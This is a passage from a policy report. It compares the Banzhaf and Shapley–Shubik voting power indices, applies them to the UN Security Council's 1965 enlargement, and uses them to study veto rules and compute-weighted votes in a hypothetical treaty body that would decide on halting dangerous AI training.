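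Coleman objected to this weighting, as Leech recalls in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002). If the aim is to measure a member's ability to turn a losing coalition into a winning one, it is hard to see why its size should matter.

Philip Straffin gave a better argument for the weighting than the imaginary queue. He showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index is also the probability that a member's vote is a swing if all members have the same chance of voting yes, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This assumption is somewhat plausible for a trigger body, because its members would be looking at the same test results, and alarming results would make all of them more likely to vote yes. Under this assumption, the two-veto body would make a finding 26.8% of the time, compared with 9.4% when members vote independently. Felsenthal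 and Machover reply that the assumption treats voters as clones, so the result is no longer truly a priori. They have a point, since the United States and China could read the same evidence and have opposite interests in what follows from it.

The gap between the indices grows with the number of small members. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) gives one member 20% of the votes, divides the rest equally among small members, and sets the quota at half the votes. With 50 small members, the large member's share of power is 47.7% by the normalised Banzhaf index and 25.5% by Shapley–Shubik. With 300, the shares are 99.9% and 24.9%.

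If 300 small members with 80% of the votes between them toss coins to decide how to vote, their yes votes come to about 40% of the total. They hardly ever come to less than 30% or more than 50%, so the large member's 20% nearly always decides the outcome. In a random line-up, the large member is equally likely to stand anywhere, and it is pivotal only if the votes ahead of it come to between 30% and 50% of the total. That range covers a quarter of the small members' 80%, so this happens about a quarter of the time.

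### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover, with William Zwicker, traced the disagreement to two ideas of power. I-power is a member's influence on whether a motion passes. P-power is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. The Banzhaf measure is a measure of I-power. The Shapley–Shubik index, which comes from the theory of bargaining games, measures P-power by estimating each member's share of a prize worth 1.

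This distinction led Felsenthal and Machover to change their view. In 1995 they thought the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable measure of a priori voting power, because under the normalised Banzhaf index a member could seem to lose power by acquiring another's vote. Three years later they concluded that the mistake was to treat a share of power as an amount of power. They now doubt that anyone can give P-power a consistent mathematical form.

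A yes–no finding looks much more like a case of I-power. Once the body makes a finding, the halt also applies to members that voted against it, and any safety it brings reaches countries outside the treaty, so the yes voters have no fixed prize to divide. Coleman made the same objection about votes in general, but allowed an exception for party conventions, where delegations that back the winning candidate can expect rewards.

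Governments in a trigger body could still bargain over something like a prize. If a finding is one vote short, the undecided government might ask for access to chips or an exemption for its own research, and one with a veto could ask for more. The Shapley–Shubik index may then give a rough idea of bargaining strength. It is only rough because the index assumes a fixed prize that is won only when a motion passes, whereas the concessions on offer would vary from case to case, and governments might also offer concessions for votes against a finding.

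The Banzhaf measure and Coleman's powers are therefore the better choice for measuring the power to block a finding. Calculating both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices does no harm, however. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) calculates both because each has its own justification. The two indices rank some countries differently in that study, which is rare.

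### A test on shareholders

Both indices are hard to test because power is seldom visible. Leech chose company shareholders as a test case because outside evidence of their power exists. Studies of American corporations in the 1920s had found that a holding of about 20% was often enough to control a company if the other shares were widely scattered. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules treated 30% as a controlling holding. A good index should therefore be close to 100% for most shareholders above 30%, and for many between 20% and 30%.

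Leech calculated both indices for 444 large British companies, using shareholdings from 1985 and 1986 and a quota of half the votes. The data left out holdings below 0.25%, so Leech did each calculation twice, once assuming the missing shares were held in the largest blocks possible and once assuming they were spread among infinitely many owners.

In 19 companies the largest shareholder had between 40% and 50% of the votes. That shareholder's Banzhaf index exceeded 95% in 18 of them, while its Shapley–Shubik index exceeded 90% in only three or four. In the 30 companies where the largest shareholder had between 30% and 40%, its Shapley–Shubik index never rose much above 60%.

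Sun Life and Liberty show how the two indices can differ. The largest shareholder had about 22% of the votes in both companies. The next largest had only 3.5% in Sun Life but over 22% in Liberty, so the largest shareholder clearly did not control Liberty. If the missing shares are assumed to be in large blocks, the largest shareholder's Banzhaf index is 98% in Sun Life and 20% in Liberty. The Shapley–Shubik index is 28% and 25%, so the presence of a similarly large rival changes it little. Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index seriously understates the power of the largest shareholder and should be rejected as an empirical measure.

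The evidence is good for bodies of that kind, but a trigger body may not be one. Leech compared the indices with expert opinion on who controls a company, not with voting records. The companies had hundreds or thousands of owners and decided by simple majority, while the twelve-member example is made up of governments and has a two-thirds quota. The result would apply best to a body that gave one member a large share of the votes and split the rest among many small members. It is much weaker evidence about vetoes, because a dominant shareholder can usually get its own proposals passed and a government with a veto often can't.

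### Calculating the indices for large bodies

A pocket calculator is enough to compute the indices for a body of twelve members. When there are many members with unequal weights, listing every combination is impractical, so programs instead count how many combinations have each total weight.

The European Economic Community's Council of Ministers of 1958 is a convenient small case. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of twelve. Belgium has a swing when the others' yes votes add up to 10 or 11. To count those cases, write each of the other members as a bracket, 1 + *x* raised to the power of its weight, and multiply the brackets:

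(1 + *x*⁴)³ (1 + *x*²) (1 + *x*)

The result is called a generating function, and the number in front of each power of *x* is the number of ways to reach that total. It is 3 for both *x*¹⁰ and *x*¹¹, so Belgium has six swings out of 32. Luxembourg needed the others to total exactly 11, but all their weights were even, so it was a dummy despite having a vote.

Dynamic programming does the same calculation with a running table. It starts with one way of reaching a total of zero and adds the members one at a time. When a member with weight *w* is added, the number of ways to reach a total *x* grows by the number of ways there were to reach *x* − *w*. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the table must also track the number of yes voters behind each total, which makes it larger and the calculation slower. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) used this method for 188 members, whose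 votes can combine in about 4 × 10⁵⁶ ways. At a quota of 85%, calculating the Banzhaf index for every member took less than three seconds, and calculating the Shapley–Shubik index took less than seven minutes.

Sampling is simpler still. A program draws random combinations of votes, or random orderings for Shapley–Shubik, and counts how often a member has a swing. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of 16.1% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The method works badly when swings are rare. If all twelve members must agree, each has a swing in only one of the 2,048 combinations of the others' votes, and 10,000 draws would find about five such cases per member.

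### A share of power is not the ability to block

That consensus rule also shows most clearly why the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices should not be read as measures of blocking power. When all twelve members must agree, each has 8.3% by both the normalised Banzhaf index and Shapley–Shubik, exactly as under the eight-vote rule. Yet any member can stop a finding alone under consensus, while it needs four partners under the eight-vote rule. The absolute Banzhaf measure falls from 16.1% to 0.05% under consensus, although every member gains a veto, because the body can hardly ever act and a member's vote rarely decides the result. Of these measures, only the power to prevent rises, from 41.6% to 100%.

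Adding up shares is just as misleading. Under the two-veto rule, four ordinary states together have 24.8% of the power by the normalised Banzhaf index, more than the United States' 19.0%, but unlike the United States they cannot block a finding. Five ordinary states can, although their combined Shapley–Shubik share is only 15.9%, less than half that of the United States.

A veto gives a member less than control. The United States can block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions, which need 85% of the votes, but Leech points out that control would also require the power to get its own proposals accepted. In the two-veto body, the United States has the maximum power to prevent action, but its power to initiate action is only 10.4%.

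Power to prevent also needs careful interpretation when it is below 100%. Under the eight-vote rule, a member's power to prevent is 41.6%, but it can stop a finding by changing sides only when the vote is exactly eight to four. The figure therefore does not mean that a member can stop two findings in five. If strong evidence brought in nine or more votes, no single member could stop the finding.

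## The UN Security Council before and after its 1965 enlargement

The UN Security Council is a good test of both indices, because a reform in 1965 changed its size and quota but left its vetoes alone. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the others for two-year terms. The reform raised the number of elected members from six to ten, and the votes needed to pass a resolution from seven of eleven to nine of fifteen. Both before and after it, the yes votes had to include all five permanent members, except on procedural questions. The calculations below treat every vote as yes or no, although in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

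### Who wanted a larger Council

Countries without a veto fought for years to gain more weight on the Council, according to *La politique de l'amendement des articles 23 et 27 de la charte* (Junn, 1972). Decolonisation was adding to their numbers. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted the enlargement by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council*, 1963). In the resolution, the Assembly called the Council's composition "inequitable and unbalanced".

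*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) notes that after such a vote, two-thirds of UN members, including every permanent member of the Council, must also ratify an amendment to the UN Charter. Any of the five permanent members could therefore have stopped the enlargement, but none did, and it took effect on 31 August 1965.

Supporters called the 1965 enlargement a great victory. Two later analyses disagreed about whether it helped the elected members, although both did the arithmetic correctly. Junn, a political scientist, used the Shapley–Shubik index and argued that it was a step backwards for them. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, used the Banzhaf index and concluded that they had gained.

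### The two periods compared

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and Shubik applied their index to the eleven-member Council and found that the five permanent members held 98.7% of the power. They also warned that a new voting system can easily contain a bias its designers neither intended nor suspected.

Under the old rule, an elected member had a swing only when all five permanent members and exactly one of the other five elected members voted yes, which could happen in 5 ways. A permanent member had a swing when the other four permanent members and at least two of the six elected members voted yes. The six elected members could vote in 64 ways. One of these had no yes votes and six had only one, so a permanent member had a swing in the remaining 57.

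Under the present rule, an elected member has a swing when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. A permanent member has one when the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes, which can happen in 848 ways. The Shapley–Shubik index of an elected member was 5 × 6! × 4! / 11! before the 1965 enlargement and is 84 × 8! × 6! / 15! now.

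| Measure | 11 members, quota 7 | 15 members, quota 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Swings of each permanent member | 57 of 1,024 | 848 of 16,384 |
| Swings of each elected member | 5 of 1,024 | 84 of 16,384 |
| Absolute Banzhaf, each permanent member | 5.57% | 5.18% |
| Absolute Banzhaf, each elected member | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Normalised Banzhaf, each permanent member | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Normalised Banzhaf, each elected member | 1.59% | 1.65% |
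| Shapley–Shubik, each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Shapley–Shubik, each elected member | 0.216% | 0.186% |
| Shapley–Shubik, all elected members together | 1.30% | 1.86% |
| Power to act | 2.78% | 2.59% |

### Did an elected member gain?

An elected member's Banzhaf power rose slightly, while its Shapley–Shubik index fell by about a seventh. In the imaginary queue used to calculate that index, an elected member of the old Council was pivotal only if it was seventh, with all five permanent members ahead of it. The chance of being seventh was 1 in 11, and the chance that all five were then ahead was 2.4%. In the present Council, an elected member has to be ninth, a chance of 1 in 15, and the chance that all five are then ahead is 2.8%. The index fell because the first chance decreased by a larger proportion than the second increased.

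The Banzhaf measure does not depend on the order in which members vote. If each member votes by coin toss, the chance that all five permanent members vote yes is 1 in 32, both before and after the enlargement. If they do, the chance that a given elected member's vote decides the result was 5 in 32 (15.6%) before the enlargement and is now 84 in 512 (16.4%).

If strong evidence makes every member 80% likely to vote yes, the chance that one elected member's vote decides the result, once the five permanent members have agreed, falls to 0.64% in the old Council and 0.28% in the new one. A motion that popular usually gets more votes than it needs, especially when there are more voters. The Shapley–Shubik index gives such cases a lot of weight, since five permanent members are much more likely to agree when everyone leans towards yes. Whether an elected member gained therefore depends on how often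 the Council is evenly split. The change is tiny on either measure, and the rise in absolute Banzhaf power means that an elected member would decide about one more vote in every 4,000.

The elected members' combined power on the Shapley–Shubik index did rise, from 1.30% to 1.86%, but ten members now share that total instead of six. Shapley and Shubik had explained in 1954 that when a decision needs the approval of several groups, a group gains power if it becomes easier to block a decision within it. The old rule required yes votes from two of the six elected members, and the new one requires four of ten.

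Junn called the group's gain negligible because its members do not vote together, but this overlooks the countries waiting for a seat. Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, point out that a country's influence depends on how often it sits on the Council as well as on its vote while it is there. If all the candidates have an equal chance of election and their number stays the same, each one's expected Shapley–Shubik power rises by 44%, the same as the group's. Countries that had never served therefore had reason to welcome the enlargement, even though those in office in 1965 had reason to agree with Junn.

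Junn thought a quota of ten would have been better. It would have raised each elected member's index to 0.42%, roughly double the original figure, and cut the Council's power to act to 1.9%. Junn similarly criticized a 1959 plan for thirteen members and a quota of eight, saying a quota of nine would have served the countries without a veto much better.

### Seven elected members can block

The elected members can also block a resolution, even if all five permanent members support it. A resolution needs four of their ten votes, so any seven of them (70%) can stop it. Before 1965 it needed only two of their six votes, so blocking took five of them (83%). If each elected member voted by coin toss, they would block 17.2% of the resolutions that all five permanent members supported, up from 10.9% under the old rule. This increase accounts for the whole fall in the Council's power to act.

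Any seven of the ten elected members can together block anything that one permanent member can, but neither index makes this collective power easy to see. In *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) calculate that all ten elected members together have slightly less Banzhaf power than one permanent member, 840 swings against 848.

Rushdi and Rushdi also describe the Council as a weighted voting body without an explicit veto rule. Each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and the quota is 39 of 45, or about 87%. If one permanent member withholds its votes, the others have only 38, so each of the five has a veto. A quota that high in a trigger body could give members vetoes that are not written in its treaty.

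### Blocking before the vote

The Council passes far more than 2.59% of the resolutions it votes on. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011) explain in *Squaring the Circle?* that members trade votes and seldom put a resolution to the vote if they expect it to fail. Under Straffin's assumption that all members have the same unknown chance of voting yes, the power to act is about 16.5% both before and after the enlargement.

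A permanent member can still veto openly, as Russia has over chemical weapons in Syria, but a private warning is often enough. Hosli and colleagues describe a 2004 French draft resolution on protecting children in armed conflict. It relied on a list of places that included Chechnya and Northern Ireland, so Russia and the United Kingdom objected. In closed talks, the drafters replaced "armed conflicts" with "situations of concern". The Council then adopted the resolution unanimously, so a voting record would contain no sign of the objections. In a body that rules on AI capability triggers, a government could likewise threaten a veto to weaken the wording of a finding until it no longer covered that government's own companies.

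A permanent member may not need its veto to block a resolution if enough other members withhold their votes. According to a count that Hosli and colleagues quote, the Soviet Union cast 105 vetoes before 1970 and the United States none. From then until the mid-1990s, the United States cast 70, and the Soviet Union and Russia together cast 19. In the early decades, the United States could usually persuade enough members to withhold their votes. Blocking a resolution this way took four partners in the old Council and takes six in the enlarged one. The enlargement may therefore have made the American veto more useful, though the arrival of new members who disagreed with the United States probably mattered more.

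O'Neill (1996), in *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council*, tried to account for such differences with a version of the Shapley–Shubik index that includes likely alliances, estimated from General Assembly votes after the Soviet Union broke up. By this measure, permanent members with unusual positions, such as China, had especially high power, and countries without a veto had almost none. This makes sense if the hardest member to persuade is usually the last to agree.

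### Proposals for more members or more vetoes

The Council has been enlarged only once, in 1965, although governments and scholars have proposed many other enlargements. Hosli and colleagues calculated the normalised Banzhaf index and the power to act for several of these proposals, in most cases assuming a quota close to today's 60%. The table adds the number of members without a veto who would have to vote together to block a decision.

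| Plan | Members | Vetoes | Quota | Members without a veto needed to block | Share of each veto holder | Share of each other member | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present Council | 15 | 5 | 9 | 7 of 10 | 16.7% | 1.65% | 2.59% |
| Six more elected seats | 21 | 5 | 13 | 9 of 16 | 13.1% | 2.15% | 1.87% |
| Six more elected seats, higher quota | 21 | 5 | 14 | 8 of 16 | 11.2% | 2.74% | 1.26% |
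| UN High-level Panel, 2004 | 24 | 5 | 14 | 11 of 19 | 13.6% | 1.68% | 2.11% |
| Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, 2005 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 11 of 20 | 12.5% | 1.87% | 1.84% |
| African Union, 2005 | 26 | 11 | 15 | 12 of 15 | 9.0% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| No vetoes | 24 | 0 | 14 | 11 of 24 | none | 4.17% | 27.1% |

Adding six elected seats and using the higher quota would cut each permanent member's share by a third. Each could still block any resolution on its own, and the Council would find it harder to pass resolutions.

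The African Union's plan, which would add six vetoes and five elected seats, has the most striking effect, cutting the Council's power to act to about a fiftieth of its present level. If members vote by coin toss, a body with *v* vetoes can pass at most 1 in 2ᵛ of its motions, because every veto holder must vote yes. That limit is 3.1% with five vetoes and 0.05% with eleven, however the other members vote. As under a consensus rule, a member with a veto would rarely decide the result, with each existing permanent member's absolute Banzhaf measure falling from 5.2% to 0.1%.

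Gould and Rablen also counted abstentions, which changes the figures, but they too found that extra vetoes make resolutions harder to pass. With the Council kept at fifteen members, turning six elected seats into permanent ones with vetoes would cut the chance of passing a resolution from 1% to 0.2%. Requiring two permanent members to vote no to block a resolution would raise the chance to 2.21%. Replacing France and the United Kingdom with the European Union as a single permanent member would raise it to nearly 1.7%. Of eight proposals, only these last two rule changes improved both the chance of passing a resolution and the fairness of representation.

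The study judged fairness by how equally citizens of different countries and regions could expect to influence the Council, and simulated 100,000 years of elections to estimate how often each country would serve. Adding elected seats made the Council fairer but less able to act. Each further seat brought a smaller gain in fairness and a larger loss in the ability to act.

Abe has proposed measuring how concentrated power is by squaring each member's share of power on the Deegan–Packel index and adding the squares. The index counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and divides the credit for each equally among its members. The result is 0.081 for the present Council and 0.116 for the Council before 1965. On the Deegan–Packel index, a permanent member has 2.5 times the power of an elected one, compared with about 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 100 on the Shapley–Shubik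 index. Abe warns that critics and defenders of the Council can each choose the index that suits them.

This measure is a poor guide to blocking. Abe applied it to the 2005 plan by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan and found that concentration would fall by about half, to 0.042, if no member had a veto and a resolution needed five of eleven permanent members and four of fourteen elected ones. The version in the table keeps all five vetoes but scores almost the same, 0.044. Abe acknowledges that the measure ignores how easily a body can decide, so a body of nine has the same concentration under unanimity as under simple majority.

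### Enlarging a trigger body that has vetoes

The table makes the same comparison for the United States and China in the twelve-member example. The first row is the two-veto rule, under which a finding needs eight votes, including those of both countries. The second adds eight ordinary states and keeps a two-thirds quota. The third gives a veto to one of the ten other states. In the last row, the United States and China can block a finding by themselves only if both vote no.

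| Version | Normalised Banzhaf, United States or China | Power to prevent, United States or China | States without a veto needed to block | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 members, quota 8, two vetoes | 19.0% | 100% | 5 of 10 | 9.4% |
| 20 members, quota 14, two vetoes | 10.9% | 100% | 7 of 18 | 3.0% |
| 12 members, quota 8, three vetoes | 18.3% | 100% | 5 of 9 | 6.3% |
| 12 members, quota 8, joint veto only | 10.4% | 52.3% | 5 of 10 | 18.0% |

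In the twenty-member version, either large power could still stop any finding alone, though negotiators could present the change as a concession because each one's share of power falls from 19.0% to 10.9%. The eight new states would join a body with a third of its former power to act. They could speak in its debates and help form a blocking coalition of seven. A state that mainly wants dangerous training to stop should ask for fewer or weaker vetoes before more seats.

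The joint veto would be much more useful to such a state. It nearly doubles the power to act, bringing it close to the 19.4% of a body with no vetoes, and still lets the United States and China block a finding that both oppose. By coincidence, each has 386 swings under both the two-veto rule and the joint veto, so its absolute Banzhaf measure is 18.8% in both cases. The joint veto does, however, reduce its power to prevent from 100% to 52.3%. That may be why neither would accept it, since an American government worried about a halt aimed at American companies could hardly count on China to vote no.

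The best time to settle the veto rules is before the treaty enters into force. Gould and Rablen thought that a weaker veto on the Security Council could only be a long-term hope, because the permanent members would have to agree to it. A body ruling on AI capability triggers would have the same problem if its treaty gave the United States and China vetoes and required both to ratify any amendment. The treaty could avoid this by having the vetoes lapse after ten years unless two-thirds of the members renewed them.

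## Weighting votes by share of computing power

A treaty can weight votes by computing power, usually called compute, so that each member's share of the votes matches its share of the world's AI chips. The United States and China, which have the most chips, would then have the most say over whether training stops, even if the treaty names neither of them.

### The case for and against

A country with hardly any AI chips loses very little from a halt. Under the eight-vote rule in the twelve-member example, eight of the ten other states could halt American and Chinese training and lose almost nothing themselves. A government that foresaw this might never sign, or might withdraw after losing a vote.

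Weighted voting may persuade powerful states to join an international body. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) lists this as its main strength, and suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because other members would not accept weighted voting. The overview is an informal note that took about twenty hours and relied partly on conversations with language models, so its details are less certain than those of a published study.

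A weighted quota also guarantees that a halt covers most of the chips. If a finding needs 80% of the votes, and votes match compute, the governments voting yes control at least 80% of the world's compute, so the halt would cover that much even if every opponent defied it. If each state had one vote instead, eight ordinary states voting yes might together control 8%.

The main objection to weighting votes by computing power is that the countries with the most votes would usually be ruling on their own companies, because the most dangerous training runs will probably take place where there are the most chips. Compute is also a poor measure of what a country stands to lose, because a dangerous system could harm a country that has no AI chips. And a government could gain votes by building more of the data centres that the body is supposed to restrain.

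Forethought adds that weighted voting exposes weaker states to exploitation and tends to reduce compliance. About 20% of international organisations used it in the decades after the Second World War. It suited commodity organisations because they had narrow functions and could weight votes by imports and exports, which are much easier to measure than compute.

### One hundred votes among twelve members

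Suppose the United States has 75 votes, China has 15, and each of the ten other states has one. These weights roughly match a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, that about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the main type of AI chip, and a cluster is a large group of them connected to work together.

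The table gives each member's share of power on the normalised Banzhaf index.

| Quota | Who must vote yes | Who has a veto | United States | China | Each other state | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 75 | The United States | The United States | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 76 | The United States and any one other member | The United States | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 50.0% |
| 80 | The United States, with China or five others | The United States | 50.2% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 40.6% |
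| 85 | The United States, with China or all ten others | The United States | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.05% | 25.0% |
| 86 to 90 | The United States and China | Both | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 91 | Both, and any one other state | Both | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.05% | 25.0% |
| 96 | Both, and any six others | Both | 19.0% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| 100 | All twelve | All twelve | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.02% |

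With a quota of 75 or less, the United States decides every vote alone, so a simple or two-thirds majority rule would leave the other eleven members with no power. At 76, the United States needs one more vote, which any other member can supply, so China's 15 votes give it no more power than a state with a single vote.

At 80 the United States needs five more votes, either from China or from any five of the ten. It has 1,662 swings: all 1,024 cases in which China votes yes, and the 638 in which China votes no but at least five of the ten vote yes. China has a swing in the 386 cases in which the United States and at most four of the ten vote yes. Each of the ten has 126 swings. The swings total 3,308, which gives the shares in the table. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the United States 65.9%, China 11.4% and each other state 2.3%.

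If a finding needs 80 votes to pass, blocking it takes more than 20. China can block a finding with any six of the ten, but the ten cannot block one by themselves. If the United States and China agree on a finding, no one else can block it.

China's share of voting power then rises fast. At a threshold of 85 it can block with a single partner, and at 86 it can block alone. From 86 to 90 the other ten states are dummies, meaning their votes never change the outcome. Above 90 the two large powers again need some of them to pass a decision. At 96 the weights reproduce the two-veto rule exactly.

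Negotiators might try to answer the main objection by excluding the state whose company is under examination from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspections. With these weights, that would give its rival the decision. If the United States could not vote, China would have 15 of the remaining 25 votes and could halt American training alone by simple majority. With a quota of 80% of the remaining votes, China would need five partners to impose a halt but could still veto one. If China could not vote, the United States would have 75 of 85 votes, or 88%, and could halt Chinese training alone under either rule.

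### How the measure decides who has a veto

China has a veto when the quota is above 100% minus its share of the votes. The way compute is measured can therefore determine whether China has a veto, and the available figures differ a great deal.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis put the share of the five largest American cloud and internet companies at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, used the same ownership database but measured China's share by electrical power. This gave about 11.5%, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same amount of computation.

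The newest figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch published these figures in October 2026 and updated the underlying database on 12 November. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker models. The 18% needs some caution because this Taiwanese news report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, although its other main figures match Epoch's.

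| Measure | Date | China's share | China has a veto at a quota above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | October 2026 | about 18% | 82% |
| Performance of GPU clusters | May 2025 | 15% | 85% |
| Electrical power of chips owned | early 2026 | about 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | about 10% | 90% |
| Computing power owned by companies | end of 2025 | just over 5% | just under 95% |

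At a quota of 88, China would have a veto under the first two measures but not under the other three. The figures have different dates and cover different sets of chips, so the table does not show that China's share fell from 15% to 5% in 2025.

The import figures also change the position of the other ten states. Suppose the United States has 72 votes, China has 10, and the ten share the remaining 18, or 1.8 each. The United States is then a dictator only up to a quota of 72. The two large powers have 82 votes together, down from 90, so they need help from the ten at any quota above 82. There is no longer a range of quotas in which both have vetoes and the ten are dummies.

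At a threshold of 80, the new weights leave every member's share of power unchanged, because the United States still needs either China or five of the ten. At a threshold of 88, the old weights gave the United States and China a veto each and no other member had any power. With the new weights, the United States can pass a finding with nine of the ten even if China votes no, and each of the ten has 3.5% of the power.

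The size of the American lead over China in computing power is just as uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at 9 to 1. The ratio is 5 to 1 by the May 2025 cluster figures, about 7 to 1 by the import figures, and about 14 to 1 by the ownership figures.

Even a treaty that specified "performance" would leave room for argument. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. This leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by this measure, but 4.6-fold by Epoch's new index of how well chips run AI agents, which includes both factors. Each government would probably favour the index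 on which its own chips do best.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count all AI chips or only those in the largest data centres, which matter most for training the most capable models. Counting only the largest data centres would probably reduce China's share of the vote. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

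### Chips rented abroad and smuggled chips

A chip may be owned in one country, located in a second, and used by a company in a third. Epoch's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and do not track where the chips are, so Chinese companies that rent chips abroad add nothing to China's share. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was trying to map these rentals, which were legal at the time.

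Suppose that Chinese companies rented data centres in Malaysia with 3% of the world's compute, and that an American company owned the chips. A treaty could reasonably give the votes for that compute to any of the three countries. If it gave them to the country whose companies use the compute, China's share of the votes would rise from 10% to 13%, and China could block any decision that required more than 87% of the votes, instead of more than 90%.

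Assigning votes by where data centres are located makes the most sense if the aim is to give votes to governments that can carry out a halt, because the host country's police can shut a data centre down. But it would give votes to countries whose companies develop few advanced models. For example, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, that it will operate with several American companies. A location rule would give all the votes for that campus to the United Arab Emirates.

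Smuggled chips could matter even more. Epoch's ownership figures exclude them, but another Epoch study estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 8% on the median estimate, or to between 6.5% and 13% across the full range. The lowest quota at which China could block a decision alone would then be between 87% and 93.5%.

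Nanos, Patel and Sherman say in *No Red Flags* (2026) that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. To get votes for those chips, the Chinese government would have to admit to having them.

### Shares that change within a year

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch. If sales keep growing at that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold will be less than a year old. Voting weights that were a year old would then leave out most of the computing power in use.

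何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. If it kept acquiring 78% and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its share of the total would reach about 75.6% after one year and 77% after two. With a fixed quota of 76, it would go from having a veto to being a dictator within two years, without any change to the treaty.

Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of computing power, measured by electrical power, will rise to about 15% by 2031. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Both forecasts could be right, since one is about electrical power and the other about performance, but they would have opposite effects on a Chinese veto.

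The United States can also influence China's share directly. 何 attributes China's low performance figure partly to export controls, and Nanos and colleagues describe further American restrictions since November. If votes depended on compute, the United States could reduce China's votes by refusing export licences, and might remove its veto. China would be unlikely to accept a rule that let its main rival do this, unless the treaty fixed the shares for some years or guaranteed China's veto separately.

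Fixed voting shares could be badly out of date by the time members voted on lifting a halt, because a halt on training need not stop countries from buying chips. But if the shares were updated during the halt, a government could move towards control of that vote by buying more chips.

### Who certifies the shares

Some institution would have to certify each member's share, and outsiders can make only rough estimates. Epoch estimates that chips of Google's own design provide between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power. That gap of 1.4 million is larger than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power that Chinese companies legally own.

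Estimates for China are even less reliable. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters.

Customs records offer an independent check because nearly all advanced AI chips, according to 何, go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacturing. The records show less about where the chips go next. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

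A government that wants votes would have reason to overstate its compute, while one that wants to avoid inspection would have reason to understate it. A treaty could use one register for both votes and inspections, so that inspectors could visit every chip a government had declared to gain votes. That should discourage governments from declaring chips they don't have, but it would do less to stop them from hiding chips, because a government planning secret training might gladly give up a few votes.

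Certification could become another veto point. If members had to approve new shares by a quota of 80, the United States could veto any revision that reduced its own share. Something close to this has happened at the International Monetary Fund.

### The IMF: a veto that protects itself

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and, by its own count, has 191 members. Most of a member's votes depend on its subscription, the money it commits to the Fund. The IMF calls this subscription a "quota", but this report uses "quota" to mean the votes needed to pass a decision.

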